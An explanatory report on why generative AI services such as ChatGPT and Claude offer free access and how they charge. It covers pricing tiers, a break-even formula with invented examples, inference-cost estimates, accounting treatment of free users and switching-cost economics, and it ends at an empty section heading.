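# Why generative AI tools start free and how their makers come to charge

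## Free tiers, trials and subscriptions in generative AI

Generative AI tools make text, images, sound or video on request. Most people use them through an app or a website, and many of those cost nothing to try. The best-known is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), a billion people were using it every week by August 2026. Anyone can use it without paying, and OpenAI also sells individual subscriptions at five prices, from $8 to $500 a month. The industry calls a service with free and paid versions *freemium*.

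Each time someone uses a generative AI service, the provider runs a trained model on specialised chips. Both the chips and their electricity are expensive. The computing cost of producing one answer, image, song or clip is called the *inference cost*. Free users don't pay for what they generate, so the provider has to cover this cost with money from another source.

### Kinds of free and cheap access

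A *free tier*, such as ChatGPT's, is a limited version of a service that stays free indefinitely. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), free accounts have been able to send unlimited text messages since August 2026, but only to the smallest of OpenAI's current models, and OpenAI still limits file uploads, image generation and voice.

A *free trial* gives full or fuller access for a limited time, after which the user pays or loses it. In *The End Of The Free Tier*, the web developer Rodríguez distinguishes opt-in trials, which require no payment details and lapse at the end, from opt-out trials, which require a card number at the start and automatically become paid accounts. One AI example is OpenAI's offer, in its *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026, of up to 30 free business seats for up to 12 months to approved laboratories at American universities. Rodríguez objects to companies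 that offer what looks like a free tier and later treat it as a trial, because people build things on a free tier expecting it to stay.

A *reverse trial* starts the user on the premium version and moves them to the free tier when the trial ends. ChatGPT's free plan was similar in early 2026. According to FreeAcademy's *ChatGPT Free Plan* (2026), free users got ten messages every five hours on GPT-5.2 Instant, after which ChatGPT switched them to the weaker GPT-5.2 Mini until the five hours were up. A true reverse trial happens only once, whereas these users regained access to the better model several times a day. ChatGPT also didn't announce the switch, so some users may never have known they were on a weaker model.

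In *penetration pricing*, a company launches at a low price to win users early and expects to profit later. ChatGPT Go, OpenAI's cheapest paid plan, may be an example. The programmer Willison (2026) traced it to a trial in India in August 2025 at ₹399 (about $4.40) a month. When Go reached the United States in January 2026, it cost $8 a month. But OpenAI may have set the first price to suit Indian incomes, and only a later price rise in India would show that it was penetration pricing.

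A *loss leader* is also offered below cost, but it is meant to bring in sales of something else to the same customers, which the company hopes will make up the loss. Tom's Guide's *Ever wonder why ChatGPT is free?* describes free ChatGPT this way, as marketing for the paid subscriptions, with sales to businesses and developers as another source of income.

A *quota* is the amount of use that a plan, free or paid, includes before the service stops, slows down or charges extra. In August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* (2026), OpenAI was testing a single allowance that ordinary chat would share with Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out longer tasks. If a provider shrinks a quota but keeps the monthly fee the same, the subscriber pays more for each use.

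A *credit* is a provider's own unit of use, and different models and outputs consume credits at different rates. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, a subscriber to one of the more expensive plans who has used up the included allowance can buy credits to keep using certain features, including Work and the programming tool Codex. When some models reach their limit, however, the subscriber can only wait for the reset.

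### Why ordinary software is cheaper to give away

Companies gave software away long before generative AI. Writing a program is expensive, but letting one more person use it costs almost nothing, so the fees from a few users can cover many free ones. Rodríguez cites the old rule of thumb that 20% of customers pay for the other 80%, then adds that even 3–5% of free users becoming paying customers is a good result.

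Low costs do not guarantee a generous free tier, however. The note-taking app Evernote used to let free users keep 100,000 notes, but in 2023 it cut the limit to 50. Text notes take up very little storage, so cost can hardly be the whole reason. Rodríguez's explanation is that a company with a large enough audience can accept losing free users for the sake of the minority who will pay.

Cloud hosting, where a company runs other people's programs and databases on its own machines, falls between ordinary software and AI. Its free users take up equipment. PlanetScale, which hosts databases, ended its free plan in 2024, and its cheapest remaining plan cost $39 a month. Its chief executive, Sam Lambert, said the company would stop giving away endless free resources for the sake of growth. Railway, a similar service, had ended its free tier a year earlier but charged only $5 a month.

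Free users are even more expensive to serve in generative AI, because each request adds to the cost. Storing a customer's old notes for another month is cheap, but answering another thousand questions means running the model another thousand times. Whether a company can afford a free user depends on what that user's requests cost and how much revenue the user brings in, which may be none. Tom's Guide plays down the cost of requests. It is right that AI companies follow the usual software pattern of a huge cost up front and a small cost for each extra user, and that one more answer costs far less than training the model did. But that small cost becomes large when multiplied by a billion people a week.

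The cost of serving users varies widely. If one person asks two short questions a day and another asks two hundred, and the answers are similar, the second person costs a hundred times as much. The gap can be even wider because heavy users also tend to ask for long answers, slow reasoning and images, which take more computing. A company that charges both people the same flat fee may lose money on the heavy user while making money on the light one.

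In December 2024, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pro, a subscription with unlimited access to its most powerful models (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*). Five weeks later, its chief executive said the plan was losing money because people used it much more than expected (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says he's losing money on OpenAI's $200-per-month subscriptions*). A high flat price with no usage limit appeals most to the heaviest users. Moving a user from free to paid therefore does not by itself ensure that the company covers its costs, which helps explain why some plans that cost hundreds of dollars still have quotas and credits.

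### Weaker and stronger versions

Free users cost money, but companies don't charge everyone a small fee, partly because people differ widely in what they would pay and the seller cannot tell who would pay more. A student with an occasional question may be willing to pay nothing, while a lawyer who drafts with the tool all day might pay $50. Any single price would turn the student away or bring in less than the lawyer would pay.

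Economists call the usual approach *price discrimination*, which means charging people different prices according to what they are willing to pay. Airlines do it with economy and business class. The seller offers a weaker version at a low price and a stronger one at a higher price, and buyers choose between them without having to prove their income or need.

In October 2026, going by OpenAI's release notes and its published prices, ChatGPT's versions for individuals in the United States looked like this:

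| Plan | Monthly price | Model in ordinary chat | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna | Yes |
| Go | $8 | GPT-6 Luna | Yes |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol | No |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6 Sol, with the larger GPT-6 Astra as an option | No |

The sorting works only if the free version is noticeably worse. Suppose, for illustration, that ten users in every hundred are professionals who value the paid version at $25 a month and the free version at $5. They will subscribe only if that leaves them at least as well off as staying on the free version, so the company can charge at most $25 − $5 = $20 a month, which brings in $200 from the ten of them. If the company improves the free version until the professionals value it at $15, the most it can charge drops to $10 and revenue halves, although the paid version is as good as before.

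Drawing on earlier game-theoretic work on AI providers, *Revenue-Sharing as Infrastructure* (Tchuente Mondjo, 2026) similarly warns that generous free access attracts users but can reduce paid revenue. A provider can avoid that loss by improving the paid version at the same time. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it lifted the limits on free text chat and, in the same announcement, gave Plus and Pro subscribers an updated Sol model and a slider to set its thinking time.

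In February 2026, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts displaying ads to some ChatGPT users in the US* (2026) reported that the $8 Go plan allowed ten times as many messages as a free account. Since August, both plans have had unlimited text chats, the same model and ads. Go's remaining advantage is higher limits on features that still have quotas, such as images and file uploads.

### ChatGPT's plans from 2022 to 2026

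ChatGPT's history covers most of the pricing moves that other AI services have made, so its dates are a useful reference.

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI (2022) releases ChatGPT, free "during the research preview", to gather feedback from users.
- **1 February 2023:** The company announces its first paid plan, ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month.
- **5 December 2024:** ChatGPT Pro goes on sale above Plus, at $200 a month.
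- **August 2025:** Go, a plan below Plus, starts in India. It reaches the United States and the rest of ChatGPT's markets on 16 January 2026, when OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) also gives notice of ads.
- **9 February 2026:** Ads begin to appear for adults in the United States on Free and Go, as a test.
- **6 August 2026:** The company announces unlimited text chats for Free and Go, starting the following week.
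- **29 September 2026:** A $500 version of Pro arrives.

OpenAI's wording in November 2022 left open the possibility that free access would end with the preview. Nine weeks later, in *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023), the company committed to keeping free access and said that subscriptions would help pay for it. At first, subscribers mainly got access at peak times, faster responses and early access to new features. This offer suited the circumstances, as Bloomberg reported that the site was often overloaded and that OpenAI was looking for ways to cover the high cost of running its products. Differences between the free and paid models became important later.

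According to Tchuente Mondjo, the industry moved from pay-per-use to freemium in 2024. He is referring to what AI companies sell to developers, who pay for each request their programs make. In consumer chat, the free version came first and the paid plan followed within months.

### The expectation that free access will end

Many people assume that free AI is temporary. Rodríguez writes of products in general that the move from free to paid "seems inevitable". He expects a company to drop its free tier once the product is mature, or once it sees that free users are not becoming paying customers. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* similarly argues that AI use is still partly subsidised, and that the subsidy will not survive investors' scrutiny once Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells shares to the public.

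Neither source settles the question for consumer chatbots. Rodríguez's main cases are hosting companies, and his article recommends several services that still had free tiers, including the website hosts Netlify and GitHub Pages. Forrester is writing for companies that buy AI for their staff, and their bills can rise while the public version stays free. After nearly four years, ChatGPT's free users can send more messages in text chats than they could before.

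Somebody still has to cover the cost. Investors can do so for a time, and cheaper models can reduce it, which is presumably why OpenAI's unlimited offer runs on its smallest model. Beyond that, there are three possible outcomes. Users may pay, either because the company limits or removes the free version or because subscribers' fees cover everyone else's use, as OpenAI proposed in 2023. Advertisers may pay, in which case the free version can stay. Or the company may close the service, as OpenAI did with its video app Sora. ChatGPT already has both paying users and advertisers.

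## What a free user costs and when the cost pays off

A free user can bring in money by seeing ads or by subscribing later. Four numbers, combined in a short formula, determine whether that money covers the cost of serving them.

### The break-even condition

Serving one free user for a month costs the company *c* dollars in inference and brings in *a* dollars from ads, where *a* is zero on a service without ads. The user has a chance *h* of subscribing during that month. Averaged over many users, *h* is the monthly *conversion rate*, the share of free users who become paying subscribers over a given period. A new subscriber is worth *L* dollars, which is everything they will pay until they cancel minus the cost of serving them over that time.

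On average, then, the month brings in *a* + *hL* and costs *c*. The free user pays off when

*a* + *hL* > *c*

and the conversion rate at which the company breaks even is

*h* = (*c* − *a*) / *L*.

A longer stay on the free tier increases the company's profit or loss on a user but never turns a loss into a profit. Suppose that each month a free user may also leave the service for good, with probability *q*. The user then stays on the free tier for an average of 1/(*h* + *q*) months, and their total value to the company is (*a* + *hL* − *c*)/(*h* + *q*). A company that loses money on each free user therefore cannot fix this by waiting or by signing up more people. It needs cheaper inference, more ad revenue, more conversions or more valuable subscribers.

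*L* depends on *churn*, the share of subscribers who cancel in a given period. If 5% cancel every month, a new subscriber pays for the first month, has a 95% chance of paying for the second, about a 90% chance of paying for the third, and so on. These chances add up to 1/0.05 = 20, so a subscriber pays for 20 months on average. *L* is the monthly profit on a subscriber multiplied by that average number of months.

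### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A subscription costs $20 a month, the company spends $8 a month serving each subscriber, and 5% of subscribers cancel each month. The company makes $12 a month from each subscriber for an average of 20 months, so *L* is $240.

| Free user | Monthly cost | Monthly ad revenue | Monthly chance of subscribing needed | Same chance over a year |
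|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no ads | $0.50 | $0 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Text, with ads | $0.50 | $0.30 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Video, no ads | $13 | $0 | 5.4% | 49% |
| Video, with ads | $13 | $0.30 | 5.3% | 48% |

The text service breaks even if about one free user in 480 subscribes each month. Rodríguez calls it a "good result" for ordinary software if 3–5% of free users subscribe, and that would be enough for the text service if it happened within a year. The video service needs almost half of its free users to subscribe within a year. Ads that cover most of a text user's cost hardly help the video service.

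*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives OpenAI's price to developers for video from its Sora 2 model as 10 cents a second. At that price, $13 would buy thirteen ten-second clips, a modest amount of video. A company can lower the cost with a quota. If the free tier allowed one such clip a month, the cost would be $1 and the break-even rate would fall to 0.4% a month, or about 5% a year.

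Cheaper subscriptions, by contrast, raise the number of subscribers a company needs. If the text service's new subscribers choose an $8 plan that costs $2 a month to serve, *L* falls to $120 and that number doubles.

### What the formula leaves out

The company pays for free use now, but a subscriber's payments arrive over many months. Economists adjust for this by *discounting*, or counting later money as worth less. If each month's delay reduces a payment's value by 1%, *L* falls from $240 to about $200, and the text user's break-even rate rises from 0.21% to 0.25%. The correction is small unless the company has to pay a lot to raise money.

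Training is a much larger omission. Leaving it out is right when deciding whether to admit one more free user, because that user doesn't add to the cost of training. But a company can break even on every free user and still lose billions. Zitron, who saw audited documents that the Financial Times verified, reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, against revenue of $13.07 billion. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had about $2 billion of revenue left after paying for inference during the four months in 2025 when GPT-5 was its main model, and that it had spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before the launch. Rival models caught up quickly, so OpenAI had little time to earn the money back from GPT-5.

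The formula also treats *c* and *h* as independent, although a more generous free tier usually raises *c* and lowers *h*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a text service with a message limit spends $0.50 a month per free user and converts 0.3% of them each month. With *L* at $240, each free user brings in $0.72 a month, for a gain of $0.22. If the company removes the limit, people send more messages, so the cost rises to $0.60, and half of those who would have subscribed don't. Each free user then brings in $0.36, for a loss of $0.24. The company would need $0.24 a month in ad revenue per free user to break even, and $0.46 to match its earlier gain.

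OpenAI lifted the limits on free text chat in August 2026. The research firm Sacra estimated that OpenAI's ad business had $1 billion in *run-rate revenue* (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) that month. That is only about 8 cents a month for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users, though many of them may not have seen any ads. OpenAI has not published how lifting the limits affected subscriptions.

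Finally, *h* varies between users and over time. The keenest users tend to subscribe early, so people still on the free tier after two years are probably less likely to convert than the newcomers were. Some subscribers would also have paid without a free tier, so the company shouldn't credit them to it. Both effects make a conversion rate measured soon after launch look better than it should.

### What free users cost OpenAI

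OpenAI does not publish what a free user costs, but press reports allow an estimate. Sevilla and colleagues cite reporting by the technology news site The Information that OpenAI spent over $8 billion on inference in 2025, including about $4.5 billion on paying users. Sacra puts the total at $8.4 billion, which leaves about $3.9 billion for free users.

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, of whom roughly 60 million paid. Dividing the $3.9 billion by the remaining 840 million gives about $4.60 per free user per year, or 39 cents a month. The real figure for 2025 must have been higher, because ChatGPT had fewer users for most of that year. If it averaged 600 million free users, which is a guess, each cost 54 cents a month. The 50 cents in the invented example is therefore about right for ChatGPT in 2025, when free users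 still had message limits.

The same method gives a rougher figure for subscribers. According to The Information, 35 million weekly users were paying for ChatGPT around July 2025. Dividing the $4.5 billion among them gives almost $11 a month each. That is probably too high, since the total seems to include the cost of serving developers who build on OpenAI's models. Thrad's *ChatGPT Inference Costs vs. Revenue*, a company blog post that gives no source for its numbers, puts the cost of a typical Plus subscriber at $3 to $8 a month. The few very heavy subscribers cost far more than either figure.

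### The cost of a message

Developers pay for OpenAI's models by the *token*, a word or piece of a word. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, the predecessor of the small model that free ChatGPT users have now, cost $1 per million tokens read and $6 per million tokens written, according to the financial data firm PitchBook (2026). Unless OpenAI sells below cost, a message costs the company no more than developers would pay for it at these prices.

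If the model reads 1,000 tokens, including the earlier part of the conversation, and writes 400, or about 300 words, a message costs a third of a cent at Luna's prices. Fifty cents would then cover almost 150 messages a month, or five a day. GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model in the same family, cost five times as much for both reading and writing, so 50 cents would cover about one message a day.

The length of the answer affects the cost as much as the choice of model. If Luna wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before replying, the message would cost over 3 cents, about ten times as much as the quick answer. Tasks that take a model many steps cost even more. PitchBook estimates that one attempt at such a task costs 13 cents on Luna and 66 cents on Sol, which at their prices is about 60,000 tokens read and 12,000 written. Four attempts on Luna would use up a free user's monthly 50 cents. A company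 can afford to offer unlimited free chat on a small model, but not unlimited free agents, which work through long tasks by themselves.

Costs have been falling quickly. In 2026, OpenAI's engineers cut inference costs by more than half for people who use ChatGPT without an account, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users*. A few hundred chips could then serve all of these guests. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, 500 chips would cost about $1 million a month, whereas OpenAI spent over $300 million a month on all its free users in 2025. However, guests get only a few features, and the report does not give the number of guests.

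Anthropic's prices have also fallen. In July 2026 its Opus 4.8 model cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, according to PitchBook. By November, Opus 5.5 cost $4 and $20, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors customers were paying about 40% less per task on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5. Anthropic's own costs may have fallen by more or less than its customers' costs.

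Inference has become cheaper, but total bills have not shrunk, because people use more of it. OpenAI spent about $1 billion on inference in the third quarter of 2024, according to *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, a report on Ed Zitron's site Where's Your Ed At. The company averaged about $2.1 billion a quarter in 2025, and Sacra reports a projection of $14.1 billion for 2026, 68% more than in 2025. Free users probably account for only part of the increase, since OpenAI has also been selling more programming and work tools, which use many more tokens than chat.

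### How many ChatGPT users pay

The subscriber counts OpenAI gave in late February and early December 2026 cover different groups. The February count of 50 million included only consumers, and OpenAI listed business users separately. The December count of 100 million, given at a press briefing, combined the two, as both Kowalski (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*, and Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, pointed out.

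| | February 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | over 900 million | about 1.2 billion |
| Consumer subscribers | over 50 million | not disclosed |
| Paying business users | over 9 million | not disclosed |
| All paying users | over 59 million | over 100 million |
| Paying share of weekly users | about 6.6% | about 8.3% |

The number of subscribers grew by about 70% in nine months, counting both consumers and business users in February. Comparing the new total of 100 million with February's 50 million consumers alone would suggest that it doubled. The 70% is approximate because all the counts are round minimums and, as Faisal notes, OpenAI has not said whether the new total includes education accounts.

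The share of users who pay also depends on how users are counted. Some people use ChatGPT once or twice a month, so a monthly count is larger than a weekly one taken at the same time, and the share who pay looks smaller. Garfinkle (2026) wrote in Fortune that ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in June. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was giving a figure of more than a billion active users by the end of July.

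The 8.3% is the share of users who are paying at one moment, so it also differs from *h* in the formula, which is the share of free users who start paying each month. The two sets of figures do give a rough estimate of *h*. Between February and December the number of paying users grew by about 41 million, or 4.6 million a month, while the number of free users averaged about 970 million. That comes to 0.47% a month, not counting new subscribers who replaced people who cancelled. If 5% of subscribers cancelled each month, as in the invented example, OpenAI needed about 4 million more new subscribers a month to replace them, so *h* would be about 0.9%.

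This is more than four times the 0.2% that the text service in the example needed. Some of the new payers are employees whose companies bought the accounts, and they may never have used the free version. Others chose the $8 Go plan, which brings in less. But even if half of the new payers had nothing to do with the free tier, *h* would be about 0.45%, which is double the break-even rate for a $20 plan and about equal to the 0.42% for an $8 plan. So subscriptions alone could plausibly have covered the cost of ChatGPT's free text users in 2026, with ad revenue on top. The weakest part of this estimate is the cost per free user, which dates from before OpenAI made text chat unlimited.

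### Where the accounts put free users

A company's accounts separate the *cost of revenue*, the expense of delivering what it sells, from other expenses such as marketing and research. Revenue minus the cost of revenue is the gross profit, and the *gross margin* is that profit as a share of revenue. Investors watch the gross margin because it helps them estimate how profitable a company could become as it grows.

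Free users don't buy anything, so it isn't obvious how a company should account for the cost of serving them. In an online forum, bfirsh, who runs an inference company, wrote that it usually goes under sales and marketing, as a cost of finding customers, and so doesn't reduce gross margin. Another commenter replied that a company could put some of it under research if free users produce data that helps improve the models.

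OpenAI seems to follow the usual practice, at least in part. Sevilla and colleagues noticed that press reports of its marketing costs conflicted. One gave $300 million for all of 2024, while a later one gave $2 billion for the first half of 2025 and said this was nearly double the 2024 total. They explain the difference by suggesting that the later figures include inference for free users. The audited accounts that Zitron saw fit this explanation, with sales and marketing rising from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025. If $3.9 billion of the 2025 spending went on free users, $1.8 billion is left for advertising, sales staff and everything else.

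OpenAI's cost of revenue, $7.5 billion in 2025, also leaves little room for spending on free users. Inference for paying users cost about $4.5 billion. OpenAI reportedly passed about 20% of its revenue, or $2.6 billion, to its partner Microsoft, and Sevilla and colleagues note that standard accounting would count this as cost of revenue. Together, these two expenses account for $7.1 billion of the total.

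Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion in 2025, mostly for computing, but OpenAI recorded only $527 million of this under sales and marketing. If the cost of free users is recorded there, most of their computing must have come from other suppliers. Otherwise, OpenAI must have recorded some of that cost elsewhere, perhaps under research, where Microsoft's charges came to $10.59 billion. Zitron thinks these charges were most likely for training.

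How healthy OpenAI's business looks depends heavily on whether inference for free users is counted. Sacra puts the company's 2025 gross margin at 33%, counting inference for all users. The margin is 43% using the audited cost of revenue, and 66% if only inference for paying users is subtracted, which is close to what ordinary software companies earn. Free users account for much of the gap between these figures. Fortune (2025) cited a report that OpenAI kept more of its revenue from paid accounts than Anthropic did after computing costs, but that Anthropic spent more efficiently on servers. Free users may explain this too, since most people who use ChatGPT do so for free, while Anthropic concentrates on business customers.

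Anthropic had to publish its accounts to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document in which an American company describes its business to investors. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An updated filing in November covered nine months, with $18.8 billion of these expenses and $33.2 billion of revenue.

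According to Sacra's profile, compute took 57 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A year earlier, Anthropic had spent $4.4 billion on compute and taken in only $2.5 billion. These figures don't show what free users cost, because the compute line includes more than serving customers and the profile gives no separate amount for the free version of Claude. The breadth of the compute line also makes it impossible to calculate a gross margin from it.

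Over those nine months, 21% of Anthropic's revenue came from subscriptions and the rest from customers who pay by use. The company pledged early in 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, so *a* is zero for Claude. A free user therefore pays off only by becoming a paying customer or leading an employer to become one.

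## Why companies price low early: habit, switching costs and user data

The break-even formula takes a subscriber's later payments as given, but how much a company can charge later depends partly on how hard it is for the customer to leave. A *switching cost* is whatever a user loses in money, time, data or habit by moving to a rival. Someone who changes banks has to redirect every regular payment, and someone who leaves a chatbot after two years loses whatever it has stored about them. Companies therefore have a reason to win customers early, before they build up switching costs with a rival.

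Klemperer (1987), in *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, showed that two companies selling to partly locked-in customers charge less at first than later, because customers won early are valuable in later sales. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, surveyed the large literature that followed.

### A model with two periods

Suppose two identical companies compete for one customer, who buys the service in each of two periods. Neither company can promise in the first period what it will charge in the second. In this invented example, serving the customer costs $5 a period, and switching companies would cost the customer $6 in time and trouble. The customer would pay more than $11 a period rather than go without. The companies value a dollar of profit in the second period at 90 cents in the first.

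In the second period, the rival can charge as little as $5 without losing money, but a customer who switches also bears the $6 switching cost, for a total of $11. The company that already has the customer can therefore charge up to $11 and make a profit of $6.

In the first period, both companies know that whoever wins the customer will make that $6 later, which is worth 0.9 × $6 = $5.40 now. If one of them charges $2, it loses $3 now but still comes out $2.40 ahead, so the other has a reason to charge $1.90. The undercutting stops only when the winner gains nothing, at a price of $5 − $5.40 = −$0.40, which means the customer gets the first period free plus 40 cents.

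| | No switching cost | $6 switching cost |
|---|---|---|
| First price | $5 | −$0.40 |
| Later price | $5 | $11 |
| Company's first-period profit | $0 | −$5.40 |
| Company's later profit, weighted at 0.9 | $0 | $5.40 |
| Customer's total payments, later ones weighted at 0.9 | $9.50 | $9.50 |

The companies make no profit overall because they compete away their later profit through low first prices. The customer pays the same in total as in a market without switching costs, but at different times. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that the low first price in this model is not predatory.

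The $11 price depends on the market ending after the second period. In a longer-lasting market, a rival that wins over a locked-in customer also gains someone who will be costly to move later, so it will offer that customer the same −$0.40 price it offers newcomers. Switching then costs the customer $6 − $0.40 = $5.60, and the old company can charge no more than that. If customers never leave the market, the 60 cents above cost that they pay each period adds up to the $5.40 that the company lost at the start. This version is closer to a monthly subscription, with old customers paying slightly more than cost for a long time instead of more than double the cost in one period.

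In practice, profits probably don't vanish completely. Klemperer (2005) reports in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* that switching costs raise profits in most of the richer models. Companies concentrate on their existing customers and try less hard to win their rivals'. Shoppers who expect a price rise later are also less attracted by a low price now. But he concedes that there is little convincing evidence from real markets and only limited evidence from laboratory experiments.

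### Competing when the price is already zero

A company can't easily charge −$0.40, because many people would open an account for the money and never return, a risk that Farrell and Klemperer also point out. At a price of zero, the company that won the customer in the two-period example would make 40 cents overall. Both companies would therefore compete for the customer by giving more away, such as a better free model or a larger quota, until the free period cost $5.40 to provide instead of $5.

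Stronger lock-in makes the free version more generous. With a switching cost of $10, the later profit is worth $9 now, so a company could spend up to $9 on the free period. Customers benefit if that money goes into the service, but if it goes into advertising, they get little in return for the higher price they pay later.

Free access makes sense in this model only if the later profit covers the cost of the free period. At a weight of 0.9, the switching cost has to be at least 1.11 times the cost of serving the customer. That is 56 cents for the text user in the earlier example, who cost 50 cents a month, and over $14 for the video user, who cost $13. The real thresholds are higher because the model assumes that every customer pays later, and only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users does. If the paying users had to cover everyone's free period, the thresholds would be about $7 for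 text and $170 for video. Plenty of people might pay $7 to avoid changing chatbots, but $170 seems implausible.

### What an AI user would lose by leaving

ChatGPT and its main rivals store facts about users and draw on past conversations in later answers. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that a user who leaves has to teach a new system their preferences from scratch, and that this burden becomes psychological when the stored material is intimate. The argument is theoretical, and the paper adds that a right to move one's data elsewhere would weaken the effect.

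Much of the stored material is text, which is easy to move. ChatGPT users have been able to download their conversations since 2023. In October 2025, Anthropic let Claude users import memories from ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. Users ask the old assistant to write out what it has stored, then paste the result into Claude. Google added import tools to Gemini in March 2026. These tools transfer a summary and some old chats, but not the user's familiarity with the old service or its connections to other apps.

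*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents will move users' data from one service to another, so the work of moving it will no longer keep users from switching. Users would still be locked in by context they can't export, such as a long record of interactions that the company has used to train a better model.

Import tools that work well also weaken the reason for free access by making it easier to switch. In the two-period example, cutting the switching cost from $6 to $2 lowers the later price from $11 to $7 but raises the first price from −$0.40 to $3.20.

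Habits are harder to move to a new tool than data. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed AI users in late 2025, mostly through online technology forums. People whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who had come to it from another tool rated it 2.82. Attachment to the first tool may explain the gap, but people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may already have left, and people who started elsewhere may have had different needs.

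Companies can also tie an assistant to another product the customer uses. Google includes Gemini in Android phones and in its email and document services, and Microsoft includes Copilot in Windows and Office. Leaving the assistant then means either leaving the larger product or paying twice. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. Of the people with a paid Copilot plan, only 28% paid for it themselves, compared with 79% for ChatGPT, and the rest got it through an employer or school. In the past month, 35% of all users had used Copilot, but only 4% had it as their main assistant. For Gemini, the figures were 77% and 25%. Bundling seems to be better at getting people to try an assistant than at making it their main one, though Zou did not test its effect directly.

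### How many assistants people use

If lock-in were strong, few people would use several competing services at once, a practice economists call *multihoming*. Measurements of it appear to conflict. *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), by the app analytics company Apptopia, found very little multihoming, whereas two surveys found a lot.

| Source | People | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awan and colleagues | 170 engaged users, late 2025 | Used two or more assistants in six months | 82% |
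| Zou | 1,999 US users, June 2026 | Had ever tried a second assistant | about 80% |
| Zou | Same users | Used different assistants for different tasks | 43% |
| Apptopia | US app users, second quarter of 2026 | Opened two or more apps at least five times in a month | 14% |

Much of the difference comes from what each source counted. Awan and colleagues recruited enthusiasts, who try more tools than most people. Apptopia counted only mobile apps, so it missed anyone who used ChatGPT on a phone and Claude in a browser at work. Its threshold of five openings a month also excludes occasional use. Zou found that 86% had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77% had used Gemini, so at least 63% must have used both, which implies a good deal of occasional use. Most people seem to know how to use a second assistant but rely mainly on one.

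Trying a rival doesn't necessarily reduce use of the old service. Apptopia compared the time users spent in an app during the 30 days before and the 30 days after they downloaded a competitor. In three of the four pairs it studied, users spent more time in the old app after the download. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, whose time in ChatGPT fell 13.5%.

Rivals have nevertheless gained market share. According to Fortune (2026), ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. ChatGPT's user numbers kept growing, so it lost share mainly because rivals grew faster. Its users are also relatively loyal. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* gives a churn rate of 25% for ChatGPT's app, the lowest of any, and 36% for Claude and Grok. These rates count people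 who stop using an app, most of whom never paid for it.

Survey results from Awan and colleagues suggest that switching costs matter, although they conclude that these costs are negligible. They asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%, or $5 a month on the $20 plan. About 44% would keep paying, 22% would move to a cheaper ChatGPT plan, 20% would switch to a competitor and 15% would stop using AI tools. Without switching costs, far more than a fifth should have chosen a competitor over a $5 increase. The sample is small, though, and people often overstate how strongly they would react to a price rise.

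Businesses also tend to keep their suppliers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that only 11% of enterprise teams changed model providers in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. Yet Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, and OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. Market shares can shift even when few teams switch because companies add a new supplier without dropping the old one, and much of the new spending goes to the new supplier.

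Developers switch between models more freely. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from many companies, commonly use several models at once. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter use, argues that the first model to solve a real problem still wins lasting customers, because they build their work around it. But OpenRouter attracts buyers who want to be able to switch. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that OpenRouter's data leave out large enterprises with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly.

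Lock-in in AI therefore seems modest. It keeps many existing customers from leaving, but does little to stop rivals from winning new customers or part of an existing customer's next purchase.

### OpenAI's flat revenue in late 2026

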